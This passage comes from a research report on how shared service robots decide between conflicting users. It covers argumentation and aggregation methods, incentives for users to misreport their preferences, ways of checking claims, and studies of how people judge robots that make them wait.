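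In one example, the caregiver wants to repeat any test that goes wrong, because the robot sometimes measures badly and people deserve a second chance. The patient is short of time, which is a reason not to repeat. With all three reasons at a strength of 0.5, repeating scores 0.6 and not repeating scores 0.4. Then the patient loses her balance during a test. This supports a second reason against repeating, a possible risk of falling, and raises its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. The reasons against repeating now add up to 1.1 and the reasons for it to 1.0. Repeating now scores 0.495 and not repeating scores 0.505, so the robot drops its plan to repeat tests.

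In another example, the caregiver is the one who doesn't want to repeat tests, because too many patients are waiting. That reason has a base score of 0.9. The patient's reason for repeating them, to get an accurate result, has a base score of 0.7, and the patient loses by 0.48 to 0.52. When some of the other patients cancel, the caregiver lowers the 0.9 to 0.6, and the decision flips. The change is sensible when fewer patients are waiting, but it also shows that either user could decide the outcome by setting their own score above or below the other's.

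In a sensitivity analysis, Civit and colleagues varied the base score for the risk of falling from 0 to 1 and kept the score of every other reason at 0.5. In the case they used, the patient wants to repeat a test and the caregiver doesn't. As the score for falling rose, the robot chose to repeat the test less often, until it never did so when it had detected a risk. So whoever sets this score largely decides how cautious the robot is. The analysis doesn't show how caregivers and patients would score their own reasons. Civit and colleagues suggest that a caregiver's health-related reasons might deserve higher scores, but they warn that this could put caregivers' preferences ahead of patients' autonomy.

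The choice of which reasons to list also matters. Civit and colleagues tested every combination of the listed reasons, with all scores at 0.5. In the same disagreement, the robot never chose to repeat in the 120 combinations that included a risk of falling. This apparent caution follows from the list, which gives the patient only one reason that directly supports repeating, her wish for an accurate result. At 0.5, that reason can at best tie with the risk of falling, which never drops below 0.5 in these combinations.

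In the opposite disagreement, even a high score for the risk of falling doesn't guarantee safety. In a case calculated by hand from the published graph, a patient has lost her balance and says she doesn't feel safe, but the caregiver wants to repeat the test. The caregiver has the two reasons from the earlier example and a third, that the patient may be in poor condition. These reasons total 1.5. On the other side, the risk of falling counts for 0.6, and the patient's fear counts for only 0.4 because she hadn't reported very bad health beforehand. The caregiver would win by 0.6 to 0.4, and the robot would have the patient repeat the test. Even if the designers had given the risk of falling the highest possible base score, 1, the caregiver would still win by 0.505 to 0.495. A safety limit that must always hold therefore needs to be a hard constraint outside the graph.

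The arrows matter as much as the scores. When every reason is active, "I'm short on time" lowers the strength of repeating by about 0.14. "I have another appointment soon" lowers it by only about 0.01, because its arrow goes to the first reason rather than to the option. If the designers had connected the appointment directly to the option, it would have counted in full. Civit and colleagues propose that a robot could use these contributions to explain its decisions, but their system doesn't yet produce explanations.

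### Adding, multiplying or protecting the worse-off user

Aggregation starts from how much each person stands to gain, which a graph of reasons doesn't record. It uses utilities, which are numbers for how good an outcome is for a person. Suppose Alice and Bob are going the same way and the robot can lead them briskly (X), at a moderate pace (Y) or slowly with a rest (Z). The utilities in this example are invented.

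| Option | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product | Worse-off user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 22.5 | 4.5 |

A robot that maximises the sum picks X. Under this utilitarian rule, only the total matters, so Alice's large gain outweighs Bob's misery. A robot that maximises the product, a rule from bargaining theory, picks Y because this rule compares options by proportional changes in utility. Moving from X to Y cuts Alice's utility by 40 per cent and quadruples Bob's. Moving on to Z would cut hers by a further 17 per cent and raise his by only 12.5 per cent. Under the third rule, the robot considers only the worst-off user and picks Z. It would still pick Z if Alice's utility there fell from 5 to 4.5, because Bob would be no worse off.

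*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) presents the three rules as settings of a single formula, in which a number α represents aversion to inequality. An α of 0 gives the sum, 1 gives the product, and as α grows without limit only the worst-off person counts. For Alice and Bob, the formula picks X when α is 0.2, Y when α is anywhere from 0.3 to 2, and Z when α is 3. A deployer who chooses one of the rules therefore decides how much total benefit to give up for equality.

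Moore and colleagues also asked people in the United States which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three equal groups. In one scenario, a proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by 101 dollars for two groups and 1 dollar for the third, while another would cut it by 51 dollars for everyone. The first proposal ranks higher if the three groups' savings are added, and the second ranks higher if they are multiplied. When the two rules disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, between 145 and 165 answers matched the product.

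A robot designer can take this as modest support for the product. When both rules agreed, only 56 of 132 answers were right, and guessing would have given about 44, so many participants seem to have found the bare numbers hard. They were also choosing policies for groups of strangers, and someone standing in a corridor who needs the bathroom may judge differently.

### What is a 4 worth to Bob?

All three rules require utilities, and nothing guarantees that Alice's 4 means the same as Bob's. Suppose Bob's legs hurt just as much, but he had used numbers ten times as large, giving X 10, Y 40 and Z 45. The sum would now pick Z, and the worst-off rule would pick X because Alice would seem to be worse off than Bob in Y and Z. Only the product would still pick Y.

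The product depends instead on where each person's scale starts. If 10 were added to each of Bob's original numbers, X would have the highest product. Bargaining theory starts each person's scale at what they get if they fail to agree, which here means the robot helps neither of them. For Bob, this could mean a slow walk alone or getting lost, and the robot probably doesn't know which.

Friends can compare utilities roughly because they know how the other person behaves when something matters. Alice and Bob have known each other for less than a minute, so they don't have that knowledge. Philosophers have also debated the claim that collective decisions need such comparisons. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that the claim is false when read narrowly, but defends a broader version. A designer could compare minutes of delay instead of utilities, but would still have to decide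 how much each person's minutes count.

### When it pays to exaggerate

Users could also misstate their numbers on purpose. If the robot maximises the sum, Bob can get Z, the slow walk, by claiming it is worth 15 to him. Capping the scale at 10 doesn't stop him, because claiming 10 is also enough. Under the product, he can get Z by claiming that Y is worth only 1. The worst-off rule favours users who claim to be badly off, so Alice can get X by claiming that Y and Z are each worth only 0.5 to her. In argumentation, the caregiver and the patient can each give their favourite reason a score of 1.

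In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove similar results for AI systems that learn from people's comparisons of possible behaviours. A method is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. Neither a recent method that maximises total utility nor one that protects the worst-off person is strategyproof. With the first, one person who misreports strategically can, in the worst case, make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad for the group. The proofs don't measure how often people misreport in practice.

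The same problem arises when robots learn what people want by watching them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game, in which a robot helps a person while learning from their behaviour exactly what they want. With one person, both sides benefit if the robot learns the truth. In a multi-principal assistance game, the robot serves several people and tries to maximise a combination of their utilities, such as the sum, so each person may want it to learn something false about their preferences.

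Suppose a robot watches how fast Alice and Bob walk and then leads them at the average speed. Alice prefers 1.2 metres per second and Bob prefers 0.6, so if both walk naturally, the robot goes at 0.9. If Alice walks at 1.8 instead, the average rises to 1.2, her preferred speed. Bob can bring it back to 0.9 by standing still.

Fickinger and colleagues wrote a program that computes this kind of overshoot against a common learning method. In a small simulated grid, it found the best misleading demonstration very quickly. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) predicts that manipulation will be difficult when a system infers preferences from actions, because people can't easily tell what it will infer. Both can be true, because the program had information that a shopper would lack about how the robot learned and what the other person had shown it. But a shopper could still guess that limping might help.

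### Gibbard's theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that there are very few methods under which no one can gain by lying. Fickinger and colleagues apply his result to robots that learn from several people. A method is straightforward if everyone has a way of acting that is best for them whatever the others do. If people may have any preferences at all, a straightforward method must limit the possible outcomes to two, let one person choose from a set of outcomes or lotteries, or pick at random between methods of these kinds.

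Serving either Alice or Bob first is a choice between two outcomes, so the robot can use a method that gives neither of them a reason to lie. It could ask both who should go first and leave the active user only if both name the other person. But this method ignores how much the outcome matters to each of them. If the robot also asks how badly each person needs to go first and adds up the answers, either of them can again gain by exaggerating, even with only two outcomes. When Alice and Bob share a trip, the robot can choose from many speeds and routes, so the exception for two outcomes doesn't apply.

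Making a method strategyproof, so that no one gains by misreporting their preferences, can also reduce total utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with *k* people and no further assumptions, a strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best possible total utility, or half for two people. They propose a partial remedy based on the median, the middle value when the reports are in order. If a third walker prefers 1.0 metre per second, the median of the three speeds is 1.0, and Alice can't change it by marching. With only two people, there is no middle report to use. Their full method is only approximately strategyproof, and it assumes that the system can adjust each relevant feature of its behaviour independently.

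### Earning the reward

Fickinger and colleagues found another way round the theorem. Demonstrating a preference often has consequences of its own. Alice gets tired if she marches, whatever the robot does later. They write the benefit that each person tries to maximise as:

β × *reward from own actions* + *reward from the robot's action*

β is the weight on the person's own actions. In the simplest version, rewards are whole numbers up to a maximum *M*, and every method is straightforward if β is greater than *M*. This is because a person who lies loses at least one unit of reward from their own actions, and that loss, multiplied by β, is more than the robot could give back. Fickinger and colleagues call a game collegial when people earn enough of the reward by their own actions for this to work.

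In an invented example, three visitors share a museum robot. Each steers it to one exhibit, and then it takes them all to the one most of them chose, drawing lots if they tie. Maya values the whale at 0.5, the mummies at 0.4 and the clocks at 0.1. Of the other two visitors, one has steered it to the mummies and one to the clocks. If Maya picks the whale, the three exhibits tie and the draw gives her 0.33 on average. If she picks the mummies, they win and she gets 0.4, so she does better by misleading the robot if she gets nothing from the steering itself.

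If the exhibit she steers to is worth as much to her as the later visit, the whale gives her 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and the mummies give her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so honesty is now the better choice. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, in votes like this, the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to mislead falls from a third to a ninth. In an earlier paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) write that the more demonstrations people give, the more weight their own actions carry.

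A brief encounter with a public robot is close to the worst case for this approach. Bob's request takes three seconds, and almost all his gain comes from what the robot does next, so β is near zero. In Fickinger and colleagues' simulated grid, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100. Nurses who work with the same robot every day might come closer to meeting this condition, because misleading it would spoil much of their own work.

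A deployer could make requests take effort, for example by having people walk to a desk to ask for priority. But this would be far harder for Bob than for a healthy young man who wants to save himself a walk, so it would deter the people who most need the robot's help.

Reputation can also discourage lying. In 2016, pranksters taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist comments in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. Reputation gives some protection to a hospital robot that knows the staff by name, but almost none to a station robot that talks to passing strangers.

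### Checking the claim

Checking users' claims is more practical in a brief encounter, because people don't have to earn anything and the robot only needs to be able to catch a lie. Suppose an airport robot first serves the person whose flight leaves soonest. Bob says his flight leaves in twenty minutes, but the robot scans his boarding pass and finds that it leaves in three hours, so he loses his place and gains nothing by lying.

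The robot doesn't have to scan everyone. Chen and Li (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers*, model queues in which nobody pays, people arrive at random, and checking a claim takes resources. In the best arrangement they find, the next available place goes to the person with the highest claim, which is checked only then. An earlier check might be wasted, since someone with a higher claim could still arrive. In the airport, the robot would ask everyone when their flight leaves, scan the pass of whoever gives the earliest time, and move to the next person if the pass doesn't match.

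The model assumes that a check reveals the whole truth and that people lose nothing by waiting, so it fits travellers imperfectly. The robot should also scan a traveller's pass before leaving them halfway to a gate.

Sometimes a deployer can't check every winner's claim. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, work out the best rule for this case. If there are five robots and enough staff to check two claims, for instance, someone gets a robot if their claim is above a cutoff and among the five strongest, or above a lower cutoff and among the two strongest. The deployer gives out any remaining robots by lottery. The lottery also makes it easier for people to be honest about a modest need, because they still have a chance of getting a robot.

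A genuine document may prove less than the rule requires. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (Huang and Lee, 2026) studies priority rules for people who can't forge evidence but can withhold it. Its main example is a housing authority that favours disabled applicants with no bad record as tenants. One document proves disability and another proves the clean record. If the authority accepts either document, it lets in people who meet only one condition, so it needs evidence that it can treat as a single proof of both conditions.

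An airport might give priority to passengers who can't walk far and have no other help. A disability card can support the first condition, but it can't show that no staff member is already bringing a wheelchair. Huang and Lee's cautious solution is to give each passenger the lowest priority of anyone who could have shown the same document. This would protect others in the queue from false claims, but it would fail a passenger who has no other help and can't prove it.

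A boarding pass at least shows the flight, but Alice has nothing to show that her child needs the bathroom, and a robot that demanded medical proof from Bob would invade his privacy. Checks are most useful for claims that already have a record, such as flights, appointments and booked assistance. For other claims, the robot has to rely on what it sees and what staff and other people tell it.

### Choosing between the methods

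| | Self-negotiation | Argumentation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Each user's ranks and current conditions | Reasons, their scores and the arrows between them | Each user's utility for every option, on comparable scales or with a known starting point |
| Explaining a decision | The robot can name the conditions that made the difference | The robot can name the reasons that counted most | The robot can show the totals, which may mean little to a user |
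| False claims | Invented conditions and self-serving ranks can pay | High scores and extra reasons can pay | Exaggeration can pay under all three rules |
| Three or more users | Two-way results can go in a circle | There is no circle, but the side with more reasons has an advantage | There is no circle, but the sum can sacrifice one person for the others |

None of the three methods has a safeguard against false claims, so each needs checks where possible. These checks add to the personal data that the robot handles. Reichert and colleagues already consider it a privacy concern that their robot must hold two users' complete data at once, and they have it delete the data when the negotiation or mission ends.

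Self-negotiation seems the best fit when two strangers want to go to different places, because it comes close to a rule of consent. Argumentation suits people who have time to give reasons and who have a record of what they said, such as a patient and a caregiver. Aggregation is most useful for a shared trip, where there are options between what the users want. If the robot is only choosing a walking speed, it can watch how Alice and Bob walk and doesn't need the utilities.

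## How do people judge a robot that puts someone else first?

However a robot chooses between Alice and Bob, the one who has to wait will form an opinion of it. Researchers have barely begun to study these opinions. In August 2024, Civit, Stower and colleagues wrote in *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts* that no one had yet explored what happens when two users want different things from one robot. Most earlier work on conflict studied disagreements between one person and the robot.

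They also thought it was unclear how a user would interpret a refusal. Bob might think the robot had malfunctioned, because it didn't do what he asked, or that it had snubbed him, because it understood him and did something else. He'll probably look for another robot if he thinks this one is broken, but he'll want a reason if he thinks it snubbed him.

The evidence on how people react to such a robot comes from online videos, written scenarios, a computer game, a picture-labelling task and one field study. Much of it predates 2025, and many of the participants had never interacted with a robot.

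### Does a good reason make the delay acceptable?

*You're delaying my task?!* (Carter, Hiatt and Rosenthal, 2022) examines how task order and motive affect people's perceptions of a robot. It helps to separate the two because Bob may mind coming second whatever the reason, or only if the robot's reason is poor.

Civit and colleagues propose, but do not test, four levels of explanation: the robot can say nothing, explain its own decision, mention that another user wants something different, or explain why the other user wants it. Hearing about the child would help Bob most, but the guide robot in his case is not allowed to reveal what it knows about Alice. If it says only "Someone else needs urgent help", it protects her privacy, but Bob has to take its word for it.

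*A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) has the most useful data on people's reasons. Its 335 participants were native English speakers recruited online in June 2023, and 93 per cent had no experience with robots. They watched videos filmed from the viewpoint of someone who lives in a high-rise, is short of time and is carrying heavy shopping. A humanoid robot delivering food reaches the lift, which has room for only one of them. Participants chose whether to let the robot go first. Those who did had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen, which the researchers added so that being generous would be inconvenient.

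Everyone faced this choice twice. The first time, the robot stopped at the lift and said nothing. The second time, it asked to go first, saying it urgently had to deliver the food before it got cold. Depending on the group, 34 to 48 per cent of people would give way to the silent robot, and 50 to 83 per cent would do so when it asked. The increase was statistically significant in five of the six groups.

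This is tentative support for explaining a delay with a reason about somebody else, in this case the customer. No group heard the request without the reason, so the request alone may have made the difference. The silent encounter also always came first, so some people may have given way the second time because they had claimed the lift the first time.

An older and much smaller survey also suggests that the purpose of the errand matters. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes how the Open Roboethics initiative asked eight people about twelve encounters between a person and a mail robot at a lift. The encounters varied by whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was already in the lift or waiting for it, and whether the person was carrying nothing, carrying something heavy or using a wheelchair. Respondents ranked four things the robot could do: give way, stand still,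 insist on taking the lift, or say that its errand was urgent and ask whether the person was in a hurry.

For ordinary mail, they wanted the robot to give way to everyone. For urgent mail, they preferred that it talk to the person, even one in a wheelchair, and they considered standing still the worst option. Talking only postpones the decision, though. If the person replies that they are in a hurry too, the robot still doesn't know who should go first.

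The initiative then used the rankings to train a real robot, a PR2. A learning program tried different responses to each situation, receiving the largest reward for the one people had ranked highest and the largest penalty for the one they had ranked lowest, until it reliably chose the highest-ranked response. Open Roboethics Institute's *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?* presents this as a way to build stakeholders' moral and social norms into a robot's behaviour. The norms came from eight people, so the project is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to public opinion.

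Hearing that a delay helps someone else probably makes it easier to accept, but these results don't isolate the effect of that reason. To isolate it, researchers would have to compare people who hear only "Would you please let me go first?" with people who also hear about the cold food, and with others who hear that the delay helps only the delivery company.

### Expecting to be overtaken

Babel and colleagues mainly studied what people expect of robots. Before each encounter, participants read either that the robot was programmed to be submissive and would give priority to humans, or that it was programmed to be dominant and wouldn't always do so. The robot then either asked politely or gave an order, "Let me go first!" After participants chose what to do, the robot either waited or took the lift, regardless of their choice. The researchers left out the combination of a dominant description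 and a robot that waits, leaving six groups of 52 to 59 people.

| What participants expected | How the robot asked | What it then did | Would let it go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would wait | Politely | Waited | 68% |
| It would wait | Politely | Went first | 62% |
| It would wait | With an order | Waited | 50% |
| It would wait | With an order | Went first | 56% |
| It would go first | Politely | Went first | 83% |
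| It would go first | With an order | Went first | 65% |

The researchers emphasise the 83 per cent, and conclude that a robot gets its way most often if people expect it to be assertive and it then asks politely and goes first. But participants chose before they saw what the robot did, so its going first can't have caused that choice, although they had watched it go first in the silent encounter. The 83 per cent also didn't differ significantly from the 68 per cent for a polite robot that people expected to wait and that did wait, or from the 65 per cent for a robot that people expected to go first and that gave an order.

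Participants also found the robot more acceptable when it asked politely and when it waited, but both differences were small. The paper doesn't report effect sizes, but by calculation from its test statistics, the wording of the request accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in acceptance, and who entered first for about 3 per cent. Politeness didn't make up for going first when people had expected the robot to wait.

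A wider gap appeared between people who had wanted the lift for themselves and people who had offered it to the robot. In the group that expected the robot to wait and heard a polite request, those who had offered it the lift gave it an average acceptance score of 0.42 after it went in, while those who had wanted the lift gave it −1.20. Those who had wanted the lift also reported much more reactance, which is the anger and resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose (5.60 against 2.43). Some of the gap may come from people who already disliked the robot and so were more likely to refuse it the lift and to give it low scores.

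People were more willing to give way to a human courier than to the robot. In the group that expected the robot to wait, heard it ask politely and saw it wait, 86 per cent said they would let a person who behaved the same way go first, compared with 68 per cent for the robot. But they had watched the robot on video and only imagined the courier, which may have made it easier to say they would give way to him.

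Babel and colleagues suggest that the public may need to start seeing service robots as closer to equals, but they have reservations. An assertive robot might push ahead of an old person who can't stand for long, and they think people should perhaps always be able to refuse a robot without feeling ashamed.

### The person who isn't there

A delay to the delivery robot affects the person waiting upstairs for dinner. A robot that queues for its owner is a clearer example. Suppose Bob stays at home and sends a robot to the pharmacy, and Alice steps in front of it with a purchase that takes three minutes. The delay doesn't harm the robot, but Bob gets his heart tablets three minutes late, so the conflict is between him and Alice.

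In *The Human Behind the Robot*, Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024) argue on these grounds that cutting in front of such a robot is much the same as cutting in front of its owner. They want respect for the rights of the people whom robots represent, not rights for robots. They worry that people won't think of the owner at all.

In an online survey, 86 people of many nationalities, with an average age of 30, read eleven short conflicts illustrated with computer-generated pictures. They used a slider from 0 to 100 per cent to show how likely they were to give the machine priority. The averages ranged from 29 per cent for an empty self-driving car competing for the same parking space to 83 per cent for a robot standing in a queue for food.

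The 83 per cent doesn't necessarily show concern for the owner. The robot was already ahead in the queue, so participants only had to accept its place, whereas they were competing with the car for a space that neither had yet taken. Some participants said they were following the rule of first come, first served, which a person can do out of habit without thinking about who the food is for. One man gave both reasons, saying that the robot was collecting food for someone and had got there first.

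A more direct test changed only whether a human was visible. Participants were 20 points more likely to give way to the self-driving car when it was full of people. They were 14 points more likely to give way to a telepresence robot, through which a distant person can see and speak, when somebody was connected to it. Babel and colleagues treat these gaps as signs of a bias, because an empty car may be on its way to collect as many people as a full one carries. That conclusion seems hasty for a car that is looking for somewhere to park, because it may already have dropped its owner off. If so, nobody is waiting for it and it makes sense to give it less priority. Participants also always judged the occupied versions in the second half of the survey, after the empty ones, which made the contrast hard to miss.

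The comments show the attitude that worries the researchers. A 61-year-old man wrote about a delivery robot, "The robot can wait. I am a human." Another man said he would feel "a little cheated" by someone who used a telepresence robot instead of waiting in person, and his complaint has some merit. Bob has as much claim to his turn as anyone in the line, but he gets to sit at home while they stand. If waiting in the queue would hurt him, sending a robot is a reasonable substitute for a chair. But someone else may send one just to avoid a dull half-hour, and Alice can't tell why a robot was sent.

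The problem gets worse when one person owns several robots. If each robot's place in a queue counts the same as a person's, an owner with five robots has five places, and a neighbour who can't afford one has to stand behind them all. Babel and colleagues raise this problem but don't resolve it. Limiting each beneficiary to one place could deal with it, provided the robots had to show whom they were acting for.

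The cited studies have mixed results on whether urgency makes people more willing to accommodate a robot. In some, people were reluctant to help a robot whose task competed with their own, even when they considered the robot's task more urgent. In a simulation, people stepped aside for robots on urgent errands, although doing so hurt their own performance.

*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) adds a little evidence from an outdoor field study on a university campus where no mobile robots were operating at the time. A robot that needed help waved a flagpole, and people who came close could look through a peephole to find out what it was unsure about. Most people took little notice. Nine passers-by said they hadn't realised that it needed anything, and two took the waving for a greeting. Two people mentioned concern for someone connected with the robot, such as its owner or whoever was expecting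 the delivery. One of them had helped because "someone's delivery is going to be late". So some people think of the absent person without prompting, but apparently not many do.

### When people begin to feel wronged

In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) measured perceived fairness at several points during a game, because a rating at the end doesn't show when somebody's opinion changed. Perceived fairness is how fair the people affected say the robot's behaviour was.

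Forty people played two-minute rounds of Space Invaders in a laboratory against a robot called Shutter, with a one-dollar bonus for each round they won. A small humanoid robot, Nao, could shoot aliens on either player's side of the screen, and its hits counted towards that player's score. In the opening round, Nao helped both players equally. In another round it helped only one player for the first minute and then both equally, and in another it helped both equally for the first minute and then only one. The favoured player was always the human for 20 of the participants and always Shutter for the other 20.

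After each round, participants watched a recording that stopped three times. At each stop, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that Nao's support towards them had been fair so far. They also rated the round as a whole.

| When the help was one-sided | After 5 seconds | After 60 seconds | After 119 seconds | Whole round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 1.60 |
| Second minute | 2.82 | 3.28 | 1.82 | 1.63 |

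Ratings fell when Nao started to favour one player. When it went back to equal help, they rose only from 1.92 to 2.22, which wasn't a statistically significant increase. Ratings of the whole round were no different whether the favouritism came early or late, and both of those rounds scored far lower than the round with equal help, which averaged 3.48.

Participants evidently didn't average their impressions, because both whole-round ratings are lower than the lowest rating at any stop. If people judge guide robots the same way, a minute of attentive service won't make up for a minute of neglect. But the rounds were very short, and participants had just watched a replay. In a longer encounter, without a recording to remind them, they might forgive or forget an early slight.

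On the whole, even the players whom Nao favoured didn't find the favouritism fair. Their ratings during the game did not differ significantly from those of the players it neglected. Averaged over all three whole rounds, the favoured players gave 2.45 and the neglected ones 1.96, a difference that just missed significance (*p* = 0.07).

Favouritism affected other judgements more clearly. Favoured players felt closer to Nao, trusted its performance more and explained its behaviour more kindly. Nao said whom it was helping, but participants had to guess why. Players who had lost out to Shutter mentioned bias in 23 per cent of their explanations, compared with 11 per cent for players who had gained. Those who had gained more often thought that Nao was changing its strategy from round to round.

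The main limitation for this report is that the rival was a machine. Claure and colleagues chose a robot because human competitors had made the sessions inconsistent in pilot tests. Shutter looked sad when it lost, but it had no use for the dollar. With a human rival, a player who received all the help might feel guilty, and a player who lost might feel humiliated as well as cheated.

### Three conditions for a grievance

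Claure and colleagues also tested Fairness Theory, which Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano developed to explain why people find things unfair at work. According to the theory, people hold someone responsible for an injustice only if three conditions are met: the event leaves a person worse off, materially or psychologically (reduced welfare); whoever is responsible could have acted differently (conduct); and the action breaks an ethical standard for the treatment of others (moral transgression).

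If the theory is right, any one of three things would remove Bob's grievance. He may have wanted to sit down for ten minutes anyway, so the wait didn't make him worse off. The robot may have been stuck behind a fire door and unable to come. Or it may have left him to get help for a man who had collapsed, which Bob agrees was right. A deployer that receives a complaint should find out which component it concerns, because an apology for the inconvenience doesn't address a charge of favouritism.

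For the test, the researchers used the answers of the 20 players who had lost out to Shutter. At each stop, these players said whether Nao's strategy reduced their chances, whether Nao had feasible alternatives, and how socially appropriate its decisions were. The researchers then checked how well different combinations of these answers identified the moments players had called unfair.

| Rule for predicting that a player felt unfairly treated | Unfair moments it caught | Correct when it predicted unfairness |
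|---|---|---|
| Reduced welfare | 91% | 86% |
| Moral transgression | 84% | 92% |
| Reduced welfare and moral transgression | 80% | 100% |
| All three components | 65% | 98% |

The full theory was a worse predictor than reduced welfare alone, and conduct was the weakest predictor of the three components. This is only weak evidence against the theory. Adding conditions to a rule can't make it identify more cases, so requiring all three components was bound to miss some. Most participants also thought Nao had alternatives throughout, so their answers about conduct did little to distinguish fair moments from unfair ones. A proper test would need rounds in which Nao plainly couldn't help, for instance because its controls had jammed.

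These figures need some caution. The 98 per cent and the 100 per cent above it can't both be right, because adding a condition to a rule that produces no false alarms can't create any. The questions about whether a decision was socially appropriate and whether it was fair are also similar, which may be why their answers had a correlation as high as 0.80.

### A robot that talks about values

If people object to moral transgressions, a deployer might hope they will listen more to a robot that seems to understand values. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with 17 students and researchers at Ghent University. Each participant sat between two Furhat robots, which are talking heads with projected faces, and chose which of two words better described a set of pictures representing a human value. The study used sets that both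 words fitted about equally well. After the participant answered, each robot announced its choice, and the participant could then change their answer.

Between blocks of these trials, the robots described other pictures. One related them to human life, saying of a mother and daughter that it is wonderful to have someone who takes care of you. The other praised the pastel colours. Fourteen of the 17 participants correctly identified the robot that was supposed to be aware of values. They rated it higher for loyalty (4.29 against 3.82 on a six-point scale) and for purity, which relates to self-discipline, but not for fairness or care.

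People weren't detectably more willing to follow the value-aware robot. They changed their answer in 2.83 per cent of the trials where only that robot disagreed with them, and in 1.02 per cent of those where only the other robot did. Based on the reported shares of the trials, these percentages work out at 3 changed answers out of 106 and 1 out of 98. Four changed answers are too few to show whether people follow one robot more than the other.

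Participants gave in much more often when both robots disagreed with them, in 15 of 66 trials (about 23 per cent). They also took longer to decide than when only one robot disagreed. This suggests that agreement between machines sways people more than a machine's apparent moral sense does. But the participants were labelling ambiguous pictures, and they lost nothing by giving in. Bob might be much harder to persuade if two robots told him that Alice should go first.

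The more useful lesson may be that a robot needs very little to seem aware of values. The researchers scripted both robots in advance, and apart from their faces and voices, the robots differed in only a few sentences. With the right sentences, a guide robot could seem loyal to everyone in the building while using a very crude rule to choose among them.

### What acceptance can and can't show

A hospital should want to know whether people will accept a robot before buying it, because the robot can't deliver anyone's medicine if people push in front of it or block its way. But a high acceptance rating doesn't show that the robot chose well.

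As in the lift study, people's ratings partly reflect whether they got what they wanted. If a shopping centre's robot serves loyalty-card holders first, and the centre surveys the people the robot has guided, most of them will have cards and little to complain about. The survey will miss anyone who gave up waiting and walked. Conversely, a good rule can get poor ratings. A patient who waits while the robot takes someone to an urgent scan may resent it because she doesn't know about the scan.

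The same study suggests that people's reactions also depend on what they expect, which a deployer can change without changing who waits. A station could put up a notice that its robots don't always give way to people, and it would probably meet less resistance. But everyone, including the old man in front of the lift, would still wait just as long.

Resentment among the people who waited doesn't prove that the robot's choice was unfair, but it is a reason to check, because they can report problems the deployer didn't know about. Their ratings are worth collecting separately from those of the people who went first.

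None of the six studies reported here involved two real users in conflict over a real robot in a public place. Two were online surveys about described situations, and one used videos of a computer-generated robot. Two others used real robots in laboratories, where the only competitor for a robot's help was another robot. The campus study used a real robot in a public place, but nobody was competing for it.

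## How can agreement between a robot's decisions and human values be measured?

People's approval of a robot depends partly on whether they got their way, so a hospital that wants to know whether its robot chooses well has to compare the decisions with some other standard. That standard could be the values users have declared, the opinions of outsiders or a published rule, and the same decisions can be rated differently depending on which is used. The research comes mostly from simulations, household scenarios and laboratories. Nobody seems to have scored a robot's choices between real users in a public place, so the main worked example here is invented.

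### Five measures

| Measure | Definition | Data needed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile conformity | Share of decisions that match what the users' declared profiles imply | Both users' ranks and current conditions | The profiles may be unjust or leave out something important |
| Agreement with independent judges | Share of decisions that match a panel's choices, corrected for chance | Descriptions of the conflicts and the judges' votes | The judges may share a prejudice or lack a crucial fact |
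| Perceived fairness | How fair the people affected say the decision was | Separate ratings from those who went first, those who waited and bystanders | Ratings depend on expectations and miss people who walked away |
| Difference in deferral | How often members of one group have to wait, minus how often everyone else does | Each person's group, opponent, need and waiting time | A gap doesn't show its own cause |
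| Rule compliance | Share of decisions that follow the published rule, among those it covers | An exact rule and the facts it refers to | A robot can follow a bad rule perfectly |

Profile conformity is the easiest measure to calculate, and Reichert and colleagues' simulated robot scored 90 out of 90 on it. But the deployer has to decide how to count conflicts that the profiles don't settle. Suppose a default such as order of arrival settles 60 of 100 conflicts, and the robot gets 10 of the other 40 wrong. It scores 90 per cent if every default counts as a match, and 75 per cent if the deployer leaves the defaults out.

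Judges may condemn a reasonable decision if they know something the robot had no way of knowing, such as that a user needed an inhaler. It would be better to ask them twice, first with only the facts the robot had and then with all of them. If they disagree with the robot the first time, that suggests it reasons badly. If they disagree only the second time, it probably needs better sensors or should ask more questions. Judges should also vote before they learn what the robot did, because people sometimes change their answers when robots disagree with them.

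A deployer also needs different judges for training and testing. *CONFIDANT* (2022), which describes a privacy controller for social robots, produced training data by asking online workers to judge 58 conversational scenarios. Sixteen contained likely privacy violations, and the other 42 were more ordinary scenes from a database of film scripts. If the same workers then tested the controller on the same scenes, a high score would mostly show that it had learned their opinions.

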